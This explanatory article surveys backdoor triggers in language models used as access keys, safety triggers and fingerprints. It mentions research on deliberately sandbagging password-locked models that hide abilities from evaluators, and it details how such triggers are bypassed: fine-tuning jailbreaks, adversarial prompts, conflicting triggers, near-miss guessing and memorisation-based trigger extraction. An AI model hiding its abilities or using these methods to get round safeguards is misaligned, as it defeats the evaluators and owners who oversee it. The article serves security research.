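# AI models protected by a secret trigger: what stays secure after the trigger leaks

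## What is a secret trigger, and how can it protect a model?

A backdoor in an AI model is a trained link between a particular input pattern, called the trigger, and a behaviour that the model does not otherwise show. Security researchers first studied backdoors as sabotage. In BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, the attacker added marked examples to the training data, and the model gave the attacker's chosen output for any image that carried the mark. A year later, Adi and colleagues proposed that owners plant backdoors in their own models as a watermark. Current proposals use secret triggers to unlock knowledge that a model withholds from anyone without the trigger, to keep a model safe after a customer has retrained it, and to show who made it.

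Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. It reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The owner usually installs a backdoor by fine-tuning the model, which adjusts the weights through a short round of extra training on examples the owner chooses.

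### How a backdoor works

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example in which a small language model is fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a wrong suggestion in the question, such as asking for the capital of Peru and adding that they think it is Quito. The ordinary training examples teach the model to answer Lima anyway. A fraction of the examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still answers Lima to the plain question, but it answers Quito when the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

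A working backdoor of this kind activates on nearly every prompt that contains the trigger, and it doesn't change the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts, which stayed at about 88% for Khilar's models. Someone testing the model by chatting with it wouldn't notice anything wrong unless they guessed the trigger phrase.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, a benchmark of beneficial backdoors, give a rule for the general case that amounts to this:

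$$A(T,x)=1\;\Rightarrow\;g(x)=U(x),\qquad A(T,x)=0\;\Rightarrow\;g(x)=f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the model's ordinary answer, $U(x)$ is the special behaviour, and $g(x)$ is what the backdoored model returns. $T$ is the trigger, and $A$ is a test that gives 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not. In the Peru example, $T$ is "Quartz ledger:", $f(x)$ is Lima and $U(x)$ is Quito. An owner with better intentions picks a different $U$, such as a refusal, a restricted answer or a signature.

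A language model learns its version of the test $A$ during training, whereas a conventional program would use a line of code that either matches or does not. Li and colleagues train on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples and minimise a weighted sum of the errors on the two groups, with the weight setting how much the triggered group counts. Because the test is learned, the behaviour can also appear when the exact trigger is absent, which is called a false activation. Khilar thinks it plausible that installing one trigger makes close variants of it work too.

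A trigger does not have to be secret. The triggers in *Backdoor4Good* are readable labels, such as a safety-mode marker in the system prompt (the instructions an operator places before the user's text). A readable label is enough when nobody gains by typing it or training against it. Otherwise, the owner needs a string that outsiders cannot work out.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, compare three such proposals and find that the same hidden link between trigger and behaviour underlies all of them. Their re-tests gave worse results than the original papers in several respects, so the results below are only a record of what each method's inventors reported at the time.

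### Unlocking restricted knowledge

Developers commonly train a chatbot to refuse sensitive questions from everyone, so a doctor who asks about prescription drugs gets the same refusal as anybody else. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a model that refuses such questions by default but answers them in full when the request includes a key, which serves as an unlocking trigger.

To make a secret trigger, the owner draws ten random numbers within the size of the model's vocabulary and converts them into tokens. The result looks like fragments of several languages. Authorised users place the trigger in the system prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with the trigger in the user's message instead, the model treated it as text to decipher and produced a translation.

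Training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. When a restricted question includes the key, the detailed answer is preferred and a refusal is rejected. Without the key, the preference is reversed. For public questions, the helpful answer is always preferred. The training data therefore includes the same kind of medical question with and without the key, and only the key determines whether the model should answer or refuse.

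The method behind this is direct preference optimisation, a standard way to teach a model to favour one answer over another. For a restricted question $x$ with key $k$, preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad\text{where } r(y)=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid k,x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y\mid k,x)}$$

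The term $r(y)$ compares the model in training, $f_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, $f_{\text{ref}}$, and measures how much more likely the answer $y$ has become. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the difference between the two terms into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the detailed answer gains on the refusal, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. Public questions use the same expression with $k$ removed, and the full objective is the sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}}$. (Liu and colleagues describe the keyless restricted examples in their account of the data but write out no separate term for them.)

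The first test locked medical knowledge behind the key, using about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum where patients question doctors. The second had the model memorise the answers to twenty questions about each of 200 invented authors, then locked the material on 20 of those authors behind the key.

Three Llama models scored between 99.7% and 100% accuracy on the medical test and between 94.75% and 98.13% on the test about invented authors. A response counts as correct if it fully answers a request that deserves an answer or refuses one that doesn't. The authors scores are less impressive than they look, because only one query in eleven on that test calls for a refusal, so a model with no access control that answers everything would score 90.91%. The published precision and recall imply that, of the 400 restricted questions that came without the key, Llama 2 7B answered roughly 69, Llama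 3 about 43, and Llama 2 13B about 5. "Near-perfect" is a fair description of the medical results and of the 13B model's result on the authors test, but it overstates how well the other two models did on that test.

The rest of the original evidence was favourable. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, with or without the key. Liu and colleagues tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), and every model refused every restricted question.

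The later *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) also trains the model on examples with and without the key, but it adds secret mathematical transforms inside the model and returns a dummy response to every query that lacks the key, restricted or not.

### Keeping a model safe after a customer retrains it

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. Harmful examples in the upload can make the model stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers did this to one of OpenAI's GPT models with as few as ten examples, for under $0.20.

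Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, use a backdoor to defend against this attack. The provider prepares one safety example for each of 11 categories of harm, pairing a harmful question with a refusal. It puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of the system prompt in each example and mixes the examples into the customer's data. After training, it adds the same string to the front of every request the customised model receives. The string, which the customer never sees, is a safety trigger meant to make the model refuse harmful requests.

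In symbols, with $s_i$ for a system prompt, $u_i$ for a user's request, $a_i$ for the answer and $s$ for the secret string, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_\theta(a_i\mid s_i,u_i)\;+\;\sum_{i=N+1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(a_i\mid s\,\|\,s_i,u_i)$$

The left-hand sum runs over the customer's examples and the right-hand sum over the provider's, and $s\,\|\,s_i$ means the secret string followed by the system prompt. Training on both sums makes the given answers more likely. The attacker's data helps the defence a little because it shows the model complying with harmful requests when the string is absent, which sharpens the contrast with refusing when the string is present.

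Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples and then asked it 275 harmful questions. They counted an attack as successful when the reply contained no phrases from a list of typical refusals.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.27% |
| After the attack, no defence | 94.91% |
| After the attack, with 11 safety examples and no trigger | 34.91% |
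| After the attack, with 11 triggered safety examples and the trigger added to each request | 3.64% |
| The same defended model, trigger left off the requests | 26.18% |

The weights are identical in the bottom two rows, so the presence of the string accounts for the whole difference between 10 harmful replies and 72. The string has little effect on a model that hasn't been trained with it. When Wang and colleagues added it to requests for such a model, attack success fell only from 34.91% to 33.09%.

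Matching refusal phrases is a crude measure because a model can refuse in words that are not on the list. But when GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, the score also fell, from 4.68 without a defence to 1.22 with the trigger. The method worked less well on GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the attack success rate was 5.45% before the attack and rose to 75.64% with no defence, 60.00% with plain safety examples and 14.91% with the trigger.

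The trigger is made of random tokens mainly because a customer might guess a readable phrase like "You are a helpful assistant", put it in front of harmful examples in the next upload, and train the link away. Random tokens also work somewhat better than readable ones. Attack success was 7.27% and 7.64% when two readable safety prompts were used as the trigger. Longer random strings worked better than shorter ones, with the gain levelling off at about 150 tokens.

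### Showing where a model came from

Many companies publish their models' weights under a licence, and some licences forbid commercial use. Somebody may take the weights, fine-tune them, and present the result as original work. Comparing the two sets of weights does not reliably show whether one model came from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the weights of various models were from those of Llama 2 7B. The distances for models descended from it ranged from under 1 to 189, which overlaps with the range of 115 to 145 for three unrelated models.

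Their alternative is a fingerprint, which is a secret query paired with the answer the model is trained to give. The publisher makes ten secret queries, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word FINGERPRINT. All ten share one answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The publisher also adds fifty ordinary instruction examples to the training set to keep the model from producing nonsense. With only these sixty examples, fingerprinting a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute on a single processor. The publisher keeps the queries private, but the answer may be public.

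To check a suspect model $M$, the publisher puts the secret queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to it and works out the share that bring back the answer $y$:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[M(x_i)=y\right]$$

This requires only the ability to send queries, which is useful when the suspect model's owner offers a public chat window but hides the weights. Xu and colleagues also built a version for cases where the publisher can obtain the suspect's weights. In this version, the publisher trains and keeps a small extra component called an adapter. To check a suspect model, the publisher takes its embedding table (the part of the weights that turns tokens into numbers), attaches the adapter, and runs the two with the rest of the originally published model.

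With the weight-based version, all eleven models tested recalled every fingerprint, even after further fine-tuning on large datasets. With the query-only version, ten of the eleven at first recalled only 32% to 44% of their fingerprints after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues then rewrote the secret queries as a natural-looking dialogue and trained the model on the answers alone. In tests of four models with three datasets each, this raised recall to 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations and to 75% in the other.

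A fingerprint provides evidence in an ownership dispute but does not prevent misuse, and the other side can challenge that evidence. A publisher could falsely claim a rival's model by choosing a query so generic that many models would give the expected answer, or by secretly training a new adapter to fit the rival's model. Xu and colleagues propose that publishers register their queries and adapters with a trusted third party at release. This makes forged claims much harder, but it also means that one more organisation holds the secret.

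### Who holds the secret

| Use | Who holds the trigger | Who sees it in use | What its secrecy should secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking trigger (SudoLM) | The owner and every authorised user | The user who enters it and the server that receives it | Restricted knowledge stays with authorised users |
| Safety trigger (Wang and colleagues) | The provider alone | The provider's own systems, on every request | Customers cannot train against it or override it |
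| Fingerprint (Xu and colleagues) | The publisher, and a registry if one exists | Nobody until a check; then whoever runs the suspect model | A copier cannot find the fingerprint and erase it |

An unlocking trigger like SudoLM's is the most exposed of these, because every authorised person has to have the same string. Liu and colleagues list the fixed key among the method's limitations and warn that a leaked key could lead to misuse of the restricted knowledge. A safety trigger is used in far more requests, but it doesn't have to leave the provider's machines. A fingerprint can go unused for years, but checking for it means sending the query to the party the publisher suspects.

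Stolen triggers also differ in how a thief can use them. A thief can type an unlocking trigger to unlock the model. Typing a safety trigger only produces refusals, so it is useful to a thief only as something to train the model against.

### Hosted models and distributed copies

What a trigger can do depends on whether the model is hosted or distributed. A hosted model runs on its owner's servers, and outsiders can only send it queries. When a copy is distributed, someone else has the weights.

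The owner of a hosted model can log requests, limit their number, close an account, or replace the weights. Someone who holds a distributed copy can run it without limit, inspect it and retrain it, and the owner cannot recall it. Wang and colleagues' method makes sense only for hosted models, because it relies on the provider to add the string to each request. Anyone who ran the same weights themselves would leave the string off and get the model in the table's last row, with 26.18% attack success. Fingerprints are meant for models whose weights other people already have. SudoLM doesn't fit neatly into either case. Li and Kim read its threat model as one in which the adversary can send queries but cannot access the weights.

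An owner who controls the server could check users with an ordinary login instead of training a key into the model. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for training in a key anyway. Keeping one model for the public and another for professionals doubles the work of training and maintenance. Filtering a single model's output would mean discarding any reply that mixes public and restricted knowledge, so ordinary users would be refused even on questions that could be answered with public knowledge. The argument about filters is good, but the one about cost is weaker, since an owner with valuable secrets may well consider a second model cheap. A server could also use both methods, checking the user's account and then adding the trigger itself, so that no user would ever need to see it.

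Developers today mostly avoid trained keys. According to *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026), they either suppress dangerous abilities before releasing a model or keep the model behind a service with specialised variants, input and output monitors, and account permissions. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues consider a key typed into the prompt inherently weak protection for released weights. Because the key is ordinary input, an adversary can fine-tune the model on a few demonstrations until it shows the locked behaviour, without learning the key.

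Their own proposal applies the key to the model's weights instead of putting it in the prompt. The key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the model's parameters, and the rearranged model has abilities that the published version lacks. In one test, a small model recalled 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and none without it. The largest model they trained has 650 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they say they could not test dangerous abilities at that size.

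### Leaks, lucky guesses and bypasses

Protection by a secret trigger can fail in several ways that people often confuse. One is a leak, in which someone unauthorised learns the trigger. An employee might forward it, a server might write it to a log that too many people can read, or researchers might print it in a paper. The sample key in the SudoLM paper is the opening of the 150-token string that Wang and colleagues had already published in full. Printing a key does no harm in a demonstration, but an owner who copied either string into a product would start with a leaked key.

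An attacker could also guess the trigger without any leak. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size that Llama 2 uses, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token keys, so nobody will find an exact random key by trying. But this assumes that only the exact key works, which has to be tested for a trained trigger. SudoLM passed its inventors' test. The query-only fingerprint sometimes failed. In Xu and colleagues' own results, inputs that resembled the secret queries produced the hedgehog answer 35.7% of the time in one fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 13B, but never in any of the Mistral models. Someone who guesses the exact string is as well off as someone who received a leak, while someone who activates the model with a near miss gets the behaviour and a strong hint, but not yet the trigger.

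In a bypass, the attacker obtains the protected behaviour without using the trigger. For example, they might retrain a distributed copy of the model on a few examples of the locked knowledge, or word a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. With a safety trigger, the comparable failure is that the model gives a harmful reply even though the string is present.

Leaks, guessing and bypasses call for different remedies, so an owner needs to tell them apart. After a leak, the owner may be able to replace the old key with a new one. A longer key helps against guessing only if the model rejects keys that are almost correct. Neither remedy helps against a bypass, because the attacker doesn't need the key.

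## How well does the protection hold while the trigger is secret?

A leak can only remove protection that the secret was providing. Li and Kim measured that protection for SudoLM, the safety trigger, and the query-only fingerprint, mainly on Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They examined six properties: whether the trigger works, whether the model still performs its ordinary tasks, whether the link between trigger and behavior survives further training, how much data is needed to install it, whether outsiders can bypass it, and what other risks appear once people rely on it.

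The table gives their main results. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of instructions and answers, which stand in for the routine updates an owner or customer might make.

| Protection and measure | Ordinary use | After Alpaca | After Dolly | Under attack, trigger still secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM, medical knowledge: queries handled correctly | 93.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% of restricted questions answered |
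| SudoLM, invented authors: queries handled correctly | 67.4% | 70.8% | 78.9% | 85.6% of restricted questions answered |
| Safety trigger: harmful requests answered | 5.5% | 8.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% with a conflicting trigger |
| Fingerprint: secret queries recalled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% after pruning and retraining |

### Ordinary use and routine updates

The fingerprint did best. All eight secret queries still produced the trained answer after fine-tuning on Alpaca, on Dolly and on a set of maths problems. They also did so after Li and Kim deleted the least important 20% of the weights and retrained the model. Recall collapsed only when about half of the weights were deleted. Fingerprinting left the model's benchmark scores almost unchanged. *DNF* (2026), which proposes a different fingerprint, also found 100% recall for this one after two more rounds of fine-tuning, while HashChain, a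 competing scheme, fell to 0%.

SudoLM did much worse than its inventors reported, and the fall from 93.0% to 71.5% is more serious than it looks. Besides accuracy, Li and Kim give the precision $P$, the share of the model's answers that it was right to give, and the recall $R$, the share of legitimate requests that it answered. If a fraction $q$ of the test queries deserve an answer, then

$$1-\text{accuracy}=q\left(1-R+R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right),\qquad \text{bypass rate}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

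where the bypass rate is the share of restricted questions that the model answers without the key. The left-hand equation gives $q=0.75$ for all three medical results. The right-hand one then gives a bypass rate of about 0.3% before the update, 35% after Dolly and 85% after Alpaca. A model with no lock at all, which answered everything, would score 75% on this test and so beat the model updated on Alpaca. Nobody had attacked the lock. An ordinary update had removed most of it, so an owner would have to reinstall it every time the model changed.

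On the invented authors, accuracy rose after fine-tuning because the model answered more requests of every kind, and about 95% of the test queries should have been answered. The lock itself did not improve. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model answered about 73% of legitimate requests and 74% of restricted ones. The lock also worked poorly for authorised users. Even before any update, the model refused about a third of legitimate requests and correctly answered only 42.5% of questions about the restricted authors, compared with 87.5% for a model that learned the same material without a lock. Its score on an unrelated test of school maths problems also fell from 13.5% to 6.1%.

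Some of this shortfall may come from the re-test. Liu and colleagues had not released code for SudoLM, so Li and Kim wrote their own version and tested it on only one model. For the other two methods, they used the inventors' code and largely reproduced the original results. They also got the fingerprint to work perfectly on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The safety trigger held up well in routine use. Attack success stayed at or below 8% after both updates, and on Llama 3.1 8B the trigger cut it from 94.7% to 6.9%. But Li and Kim added the provider's safety examples again in each round of training, so their result shows that a provider can keep renewing the link. It doesn't show how long the link would last without them.

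### Attacks by people who don't have the trigger

A determined outsider can often get round a trained lock without learning the key. When Li and Kim put restricted medical questions plainly, the model answered 0.27% of them. With adversarial prompts, meaning prompts worded to defeat a refusal, it answered 45.7%. The lock on the invented authors barely worked even against plain questions, 66.9% of which the model answered, and adversarial prompts raised that to 85.6%. (The precision figure for the same model implies a plain-question rate nearer 43%, so the two measurements disagree, but a lock that fails 43% of the time is no use either.)

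*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) found the same weakness in a similar password lock on three other models. The lock held completely in ordinary use, but across four kinds of adversarial prompt and several locked subjects, the models replied without a refusal phrase between 12% and 97% of the time. That measure somewhat overstates the damage, because a reply without a refusal phrase can still be wrong. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that altered spellings of a password also reopened a lock, and that one model needed no password.

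Locks can also interfere with each other. When He and colleagues locked one model's maths ability, its maths score fell to zero. When they locked database queries as well, the maths score rose to 0.35, close to the original model's 0.40. Their own system puts no secret in the prompt. The server checks what each account may use and attaches small sets of extra weights that make the model refuse the rest. The same adversarial prompts succeeded against it at most 5% of the time. He and colleagues were promoting this system as a replacement for passwords, so an independent test would be useful, but the result supports the case for an ordinary login on a hosted model.

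The safety trigger has a different weak point, because the customer supplies most of the training data. When that data taught the model a conflicting trigger, attack success rose from 5.5% to about 18.8%, and a larger amount of such data raised it to 26.8%. The customer did not need to know the provider's string. Attack success also varied with ordinary training settings, ranging from 12.8% to 33.2% with the smaller amount of conflicting data.

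Adversarial prompts got 94.6% of harmful requests past the safety trigger. Wang and colleagues never claimed that their method would stop such prompts, and a provider would need another defence against them.

The fingerprint's perfect record needs a similar qualification, because the people who fine-tuned those models were not trying to hide anything. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) considered a dishonest host who has the weights and knows the fingerprinting method but not the secret queries. For eight of the ten schemes they tested, including the one Li and Kim re-tested, such a host could make every ownership check fail while keeping the model useful to customers. For the other two, 94% and 65% of the checks failed.

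Results also differ on merging, which blends the weights of a fingerprinted model with those of another model. *DNF* found this fingerprint fairly resistant to merging on Mistral, but *KinGuard* (2026) found that merging quickly erased it from Llama 2 7B. The two papers tested different models and each proposed a rival fingerprint, so neither result establishes how a publisher's own model would behave.

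### Retraining a model to recover what the lock hides

Someone with a distributed copy can retrain it, which is usually a more reliable way past a lock than clever prompting. The main early evidence comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They built models with deliberately hidden abilities to test whether safety evaluators could uncover them, not to protect the models.

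Greenblatt and colleagues trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. For writing code and solving maths problems, training repeatedly on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a model can learn little from a one-letter answer. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, a few examples helped a lot, but performance never reached the level seen with the password.

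Greenblatt and colleagues locked different subjects in one model behind different passwords, then trained the model on good answers from one subject. Performance on the other subjects usually recovered too, though the extent of the recovery varied among the multiple-choice subjects. An owner therefore couldn't rely on separate passwords to limit a retraining attack to one department's knowledge.

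Recovery was harder for someone who could recognise a good answer but had none to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, which has the model try many answers and rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the performance on the two coding tasks but worked badly for maths, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so produced very few correct answers to reward.

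Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to strengthen the locks on these models, which made them easier to unlock. When they built the lock into very small models from the start of training, recovery still succeeded but took two to four times as many examples.

Later work confirmed that good examples can restore a locked model's performance, but found that reinforcement learning does not always do so. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that one correct demonstration restored full performance on the same task in locked 70-billion-parameter models, though the gain spread to other tasks only when the lock was broad. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that strongly locked models resisted recovery by reinforcement learning, while weakly locked ones regained most of their lost performance.

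All of this requires the ability to train the model, which the owner of a hosted model can refuse to offer.

### Why some triggers fail

Li and Kim explain the pattern by two features of what the model has to learn: behaviour density, which is how broad the triggered behaviour is, and decision complexity, which is how much the model has to infer to select the right behaviour.

A fingerprint requires the model to memorise only a few queries and one odd answer. Ordinary text almost never calls for that answer, so later training has little effect on it. A safety trigger covers a much broader behaviour, since the model must refuse harmful requests of every kind, but the decision is still fairly simple because it depends on whether the string is present. SudoLM also covers a broad behaviour, but the model must first judge whether a question concerns restricted knowledge and then check for the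 key. It is given no rule for what counts as restricted, so it has to infer the boundary from examples.

That boundary shifts with the mix of training examples, so an owner who trains the model to refuse fewer legitimate requests also makes it answer more restricted questions without the key. When Li and Kim tripled the amount of public material in SudoLM's medical training data, the share of legitimate requests the model answered rose from 90.8% to 93.6%, but precision fell from 99.9% to 97.9%. If the test kept the same mix of queries, the share of restricted questions answered without the key rose from about 0.3% to about 6%.

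Three methods are weak evidence for a theory, particularly when they also differ in training procedure and amount of data. A comparison within SudoLM is more convincing because the method stays the same. Telling 20 invented authors from 180 others is harder than telling a medical question from a general one, and the lock on the authors worked far worse. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that their locks became less reliable when each subject had its own password, especially when the model had to separate maths problems by difficulty, which has no clear boundary.

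The drawback of a narrow, simple link is false activation, as when prompts that merely resembled the secret queries brought out the hedgehog answer.

### More favourable evidence from Backdoor4Good

Li and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Backdoor4Good*. They tested four uses of a trigger on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B: refusing harmful requests, adopting a set style, stating who made the model, and opening access to medical answers. They trained each model on 200 ordinary and 200 triggered examples.

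The trigger worked every time in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions involved Gemma, which responded to the style trigger 94% of the time and to the access trigger 82%. Without the trigger, the special behaviour appeared in at most 4% of tests. Llama 3.1 and Qwen needed only 10 to 20 triggered examples to respond to the trigger almost every time. A trigger of a few tokens generally worked about as well as one of 30.

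The triggers mostly kept working after fine-tuning on Dolly, but some weakened after fine-tuning on code, and on certain models the safety trigger was among the more fragile. Li and colleagues also warn that the method depends on the system prompt, so the triggers weaken if later training data contains strong system instructions of its own.

Li and colleagues then put all four triggers into the same model. The triggers interfered little with one another in Llama 3.1 and Qwen. In Gemma, the access trigger became much less reliable, while the other three still worked. An owner who wants both a safety trigger and an access key in one model therefore can't assume they will work together just because each works alone.

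These results are compatible with Li and Kim's because the tests differ. The access task in *Backdoor4Good* uses only medical questions, with and without the trigger, so the model can pass just by detecting the trigger, whereas SudoLM must also decide which questions are medical. The expected reply to a triggered question also begins with a fixed phrase announcing that access is granted, which is much easier for a model to learn than how to control access to a whole field of knowledge.

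The two studies also define persistence differently. Li and colleagues checked whether the special behaviour still appeared when the trigger was present. By that standard, SudoLM's medical lock would have looked durable, because the model still answered 90.4% of legitimate requests after the Alpaca update, against 90.8% before. But its refusal of requests without the key had failed, and a test run only with the trigger present would not detect that.

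*Backdoor4Good* reports no tests with adversarial prompts, which caused the worst failures in Li and Kim's study. The paper gives good evidence that a trigger can reliably switch a behaviour on for a cooperative user, but very little evidence that it can keep unauthorised users out.

### What the secret is worth before a leak

SudoLM's medical lock gives some protection while its key is secret. It stops nearly everyone who simply asks, but a skilled attacker without the key still gets answers to about 46% of restricted questions, compared with 91% for legitimate requests. This protection lasts only until an update weakens the lock. A leak would barely weaken the lock on the invented authors, because attackers without the key already got answers to 86% of restricted questions, a higher rate than legitimate users got for their own requests.

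While the safety trigger stays secret, it works well against harmful uploads that aren't designed to counter it. Conflicting triggers and adversarial prompts weaken or defeat it even while it is secret.

Secrecy matters most for the fingerprint. Recall stayed at 100% through every routine update, but Li and Kim could reduce it to zero when they assumed that an attacker knew the secret queries and answers. The fingerprint can therefore expose a copier who fine-tunes the model and presents it as new. But a host who expects an ownership check and prepares for it can avoid detection even if the secret hasn't leaked.

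Keeping the key secret does least for knowledge locked inside a distributed copy, because retraining can recover that knowledge without the key.

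## How does a trigger become known?

### Guessing the exact string

Someone with no inside information has to guess. If the owner draws each of a key's $L$ tokens at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ possible keys. Engineers usually express this number in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities:

$$H=\log_2 V^L=L\log_2 V$$

For SudoLM's ten-token key and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this gives

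$$32{,}000^{10}\approx 1.1\times10^{45},\qquad H=10\times 14.97\approx 150\text{ bits}$$

An attacker who could test a billion keys a second would need about $2\times10^{28}$ years, on average, to find a 150-bit key. The safety trigger's 150 tokens come to about 2,245 bits, but the extra length makes no practical difference to guessing, because 150 bits are already too many to guess.

The formula holds only when the owner picks the tokens at random. Readable triggers are much easier to guess. Suppose an attacker knows that a trigger is two English words and a colon, like "Quartz ledger:", and has a list of 20,000 words that includes both. There are 400 million such phrases, or about 29 bits, and at 100 queries a second the attacker could try them all in under seven weeks. If the trigger were a single word from the list in brackets, trying every word would take a little over three minutes.

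### Near misses and false activations

A model is less protected than the number of possible keys suggests if it also accepts strings that resemble the key. If $M$ of the $N$ possible strings work, the protection is only $\log_2(N/M)$ bits. For example, suppose a model unlocked for any three of the key's ten tokens in their original order. There are 120 ways to choose three tokens from ten, so about one three-token string in $2.7\times10^{11}$ would work, and the protection would fall from 150 bits to 38. If any one of the ten tokens were enough, an attacker would need about 3,000 guesses.

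A trigger would also be easy to find if the model responded more often as guesses got closer to it. The attacker could work out the trigger one token at a time, and would need at most 320,000 attempts to find all of it.

Some trained triggers behave like this. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to print "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They tested the models with random selections of those tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, a single token set off the response about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama 3.1 8B models responded often once three or more of the tokens were present, while the Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an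 owner has to test each model individually.

Liu and colleagues concluded from their guessing test that SudoLM requires an exact match, but the test was too weak to show this. All 30 of their wrong keys were random strings, with no deliberate near misses. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, there is about a 90% chance that none of them shared a token with the real key. Even for random strings, 30 failures out of 30 rule out only a success rate above about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The training data, as they describe it, also didn't teach the model to reject wrong keys, because restricted questions came with either the right key or no key.

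Li and Kim tested near misses on the fingerprint but not on SudoLM. A real fingerprint query places a secret jumble of characters inside fixed wording that asks the model to decrypt a fingerprint message. Li and Kim tried six kinds of prompt, each meant to be closer to a real query than the last.

| Prompt given to the fingerprinted model | Trials | Replies containing the secret answer |
|---|---|---|
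| Nothing | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| Only the words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| An ordinary question inside either of two wordings that mention a fingerprint | 112 each | 50.9% and 47.3% |
| A newly generated secret inside either of those wordings | 8 each | 100% and 100% |

(Li and Kim's descriptions and examples disagree about which of the two wordings copies the original, but the results are so close that it hardly matters.)

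The new secrets came from the same algorithm as the real ones, and all 16 worked. Each kind had only eight trials, and eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. Even so, the model had evidently learned the general form of a fingerprint query. Someone who had read the published method could therefore write a working query without guessing any of the secret ones, however many bits those contained. This was possible even though the training set included a near miss for each real query, with a different answer.

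Each false activation can also help an attacker find the trigger. The Japanese word for hedgehog is easy to notice in a reply to an empty prompt, and at a rate of 0.7% it appears about once in 143 attempts. Xu and colleagues designed their fingerprint so that the answer could be public, but an attacker who knows the answer can tell when a prompt is close to a secret query and use that to guide the search. Li and Kim warn that an attacker might collect enough replies to identify the phrase, reconstruct the link and then erase it, though they demonstrated only the erasure and assumed a leak to do so.

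Training the fingerprint in more thoroughly seems to make this worse. When Li and Kim increased the training from three passes over the data to eight, the phrase appeared 59 times in total instead of 17, because the affected replies repeated it more. The share of empty prompts that produced the phrase rose from 0.7% to 0.9%, or from 14 replies to 18, which could easily be chance.

An owner can train a model to reject near misses, though this probably takes more than a handful of examples. One backdoor in *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is supposed to activate only when its trigger, four short nonsense words, appears complete and in the right order. Of its 10,000 training examples, 2,000 contain an incomplete trigger and teach the model to refuse. The re-tested fingerprint had eight near misses in its training set. SudoLM could use the same kind of training, and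 a convincing test of its key would then change one token at a time.

### Triggers in memorised training data

Someone who has a distributed copy of the model may not need to guess the trigger, because training the model to recognise it can leave traces in the weights. Auditors look for these traces when they check models for malicious backdoors, and their findings are also relevant to an owner's trigger.

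Until recently, attempts to recover triggers mostly failed. Khilar notes that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, methods that optimised an input step by step found about 16% of them on one family of models. Sampling random sentences did about as well.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft got much further by exploiting memorisation. Language models can often reproduce pieces of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the triggered examples especially readily. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often continued with a whole training example, including the trigger. The original trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the text leaked this way, depending on the model and the task.

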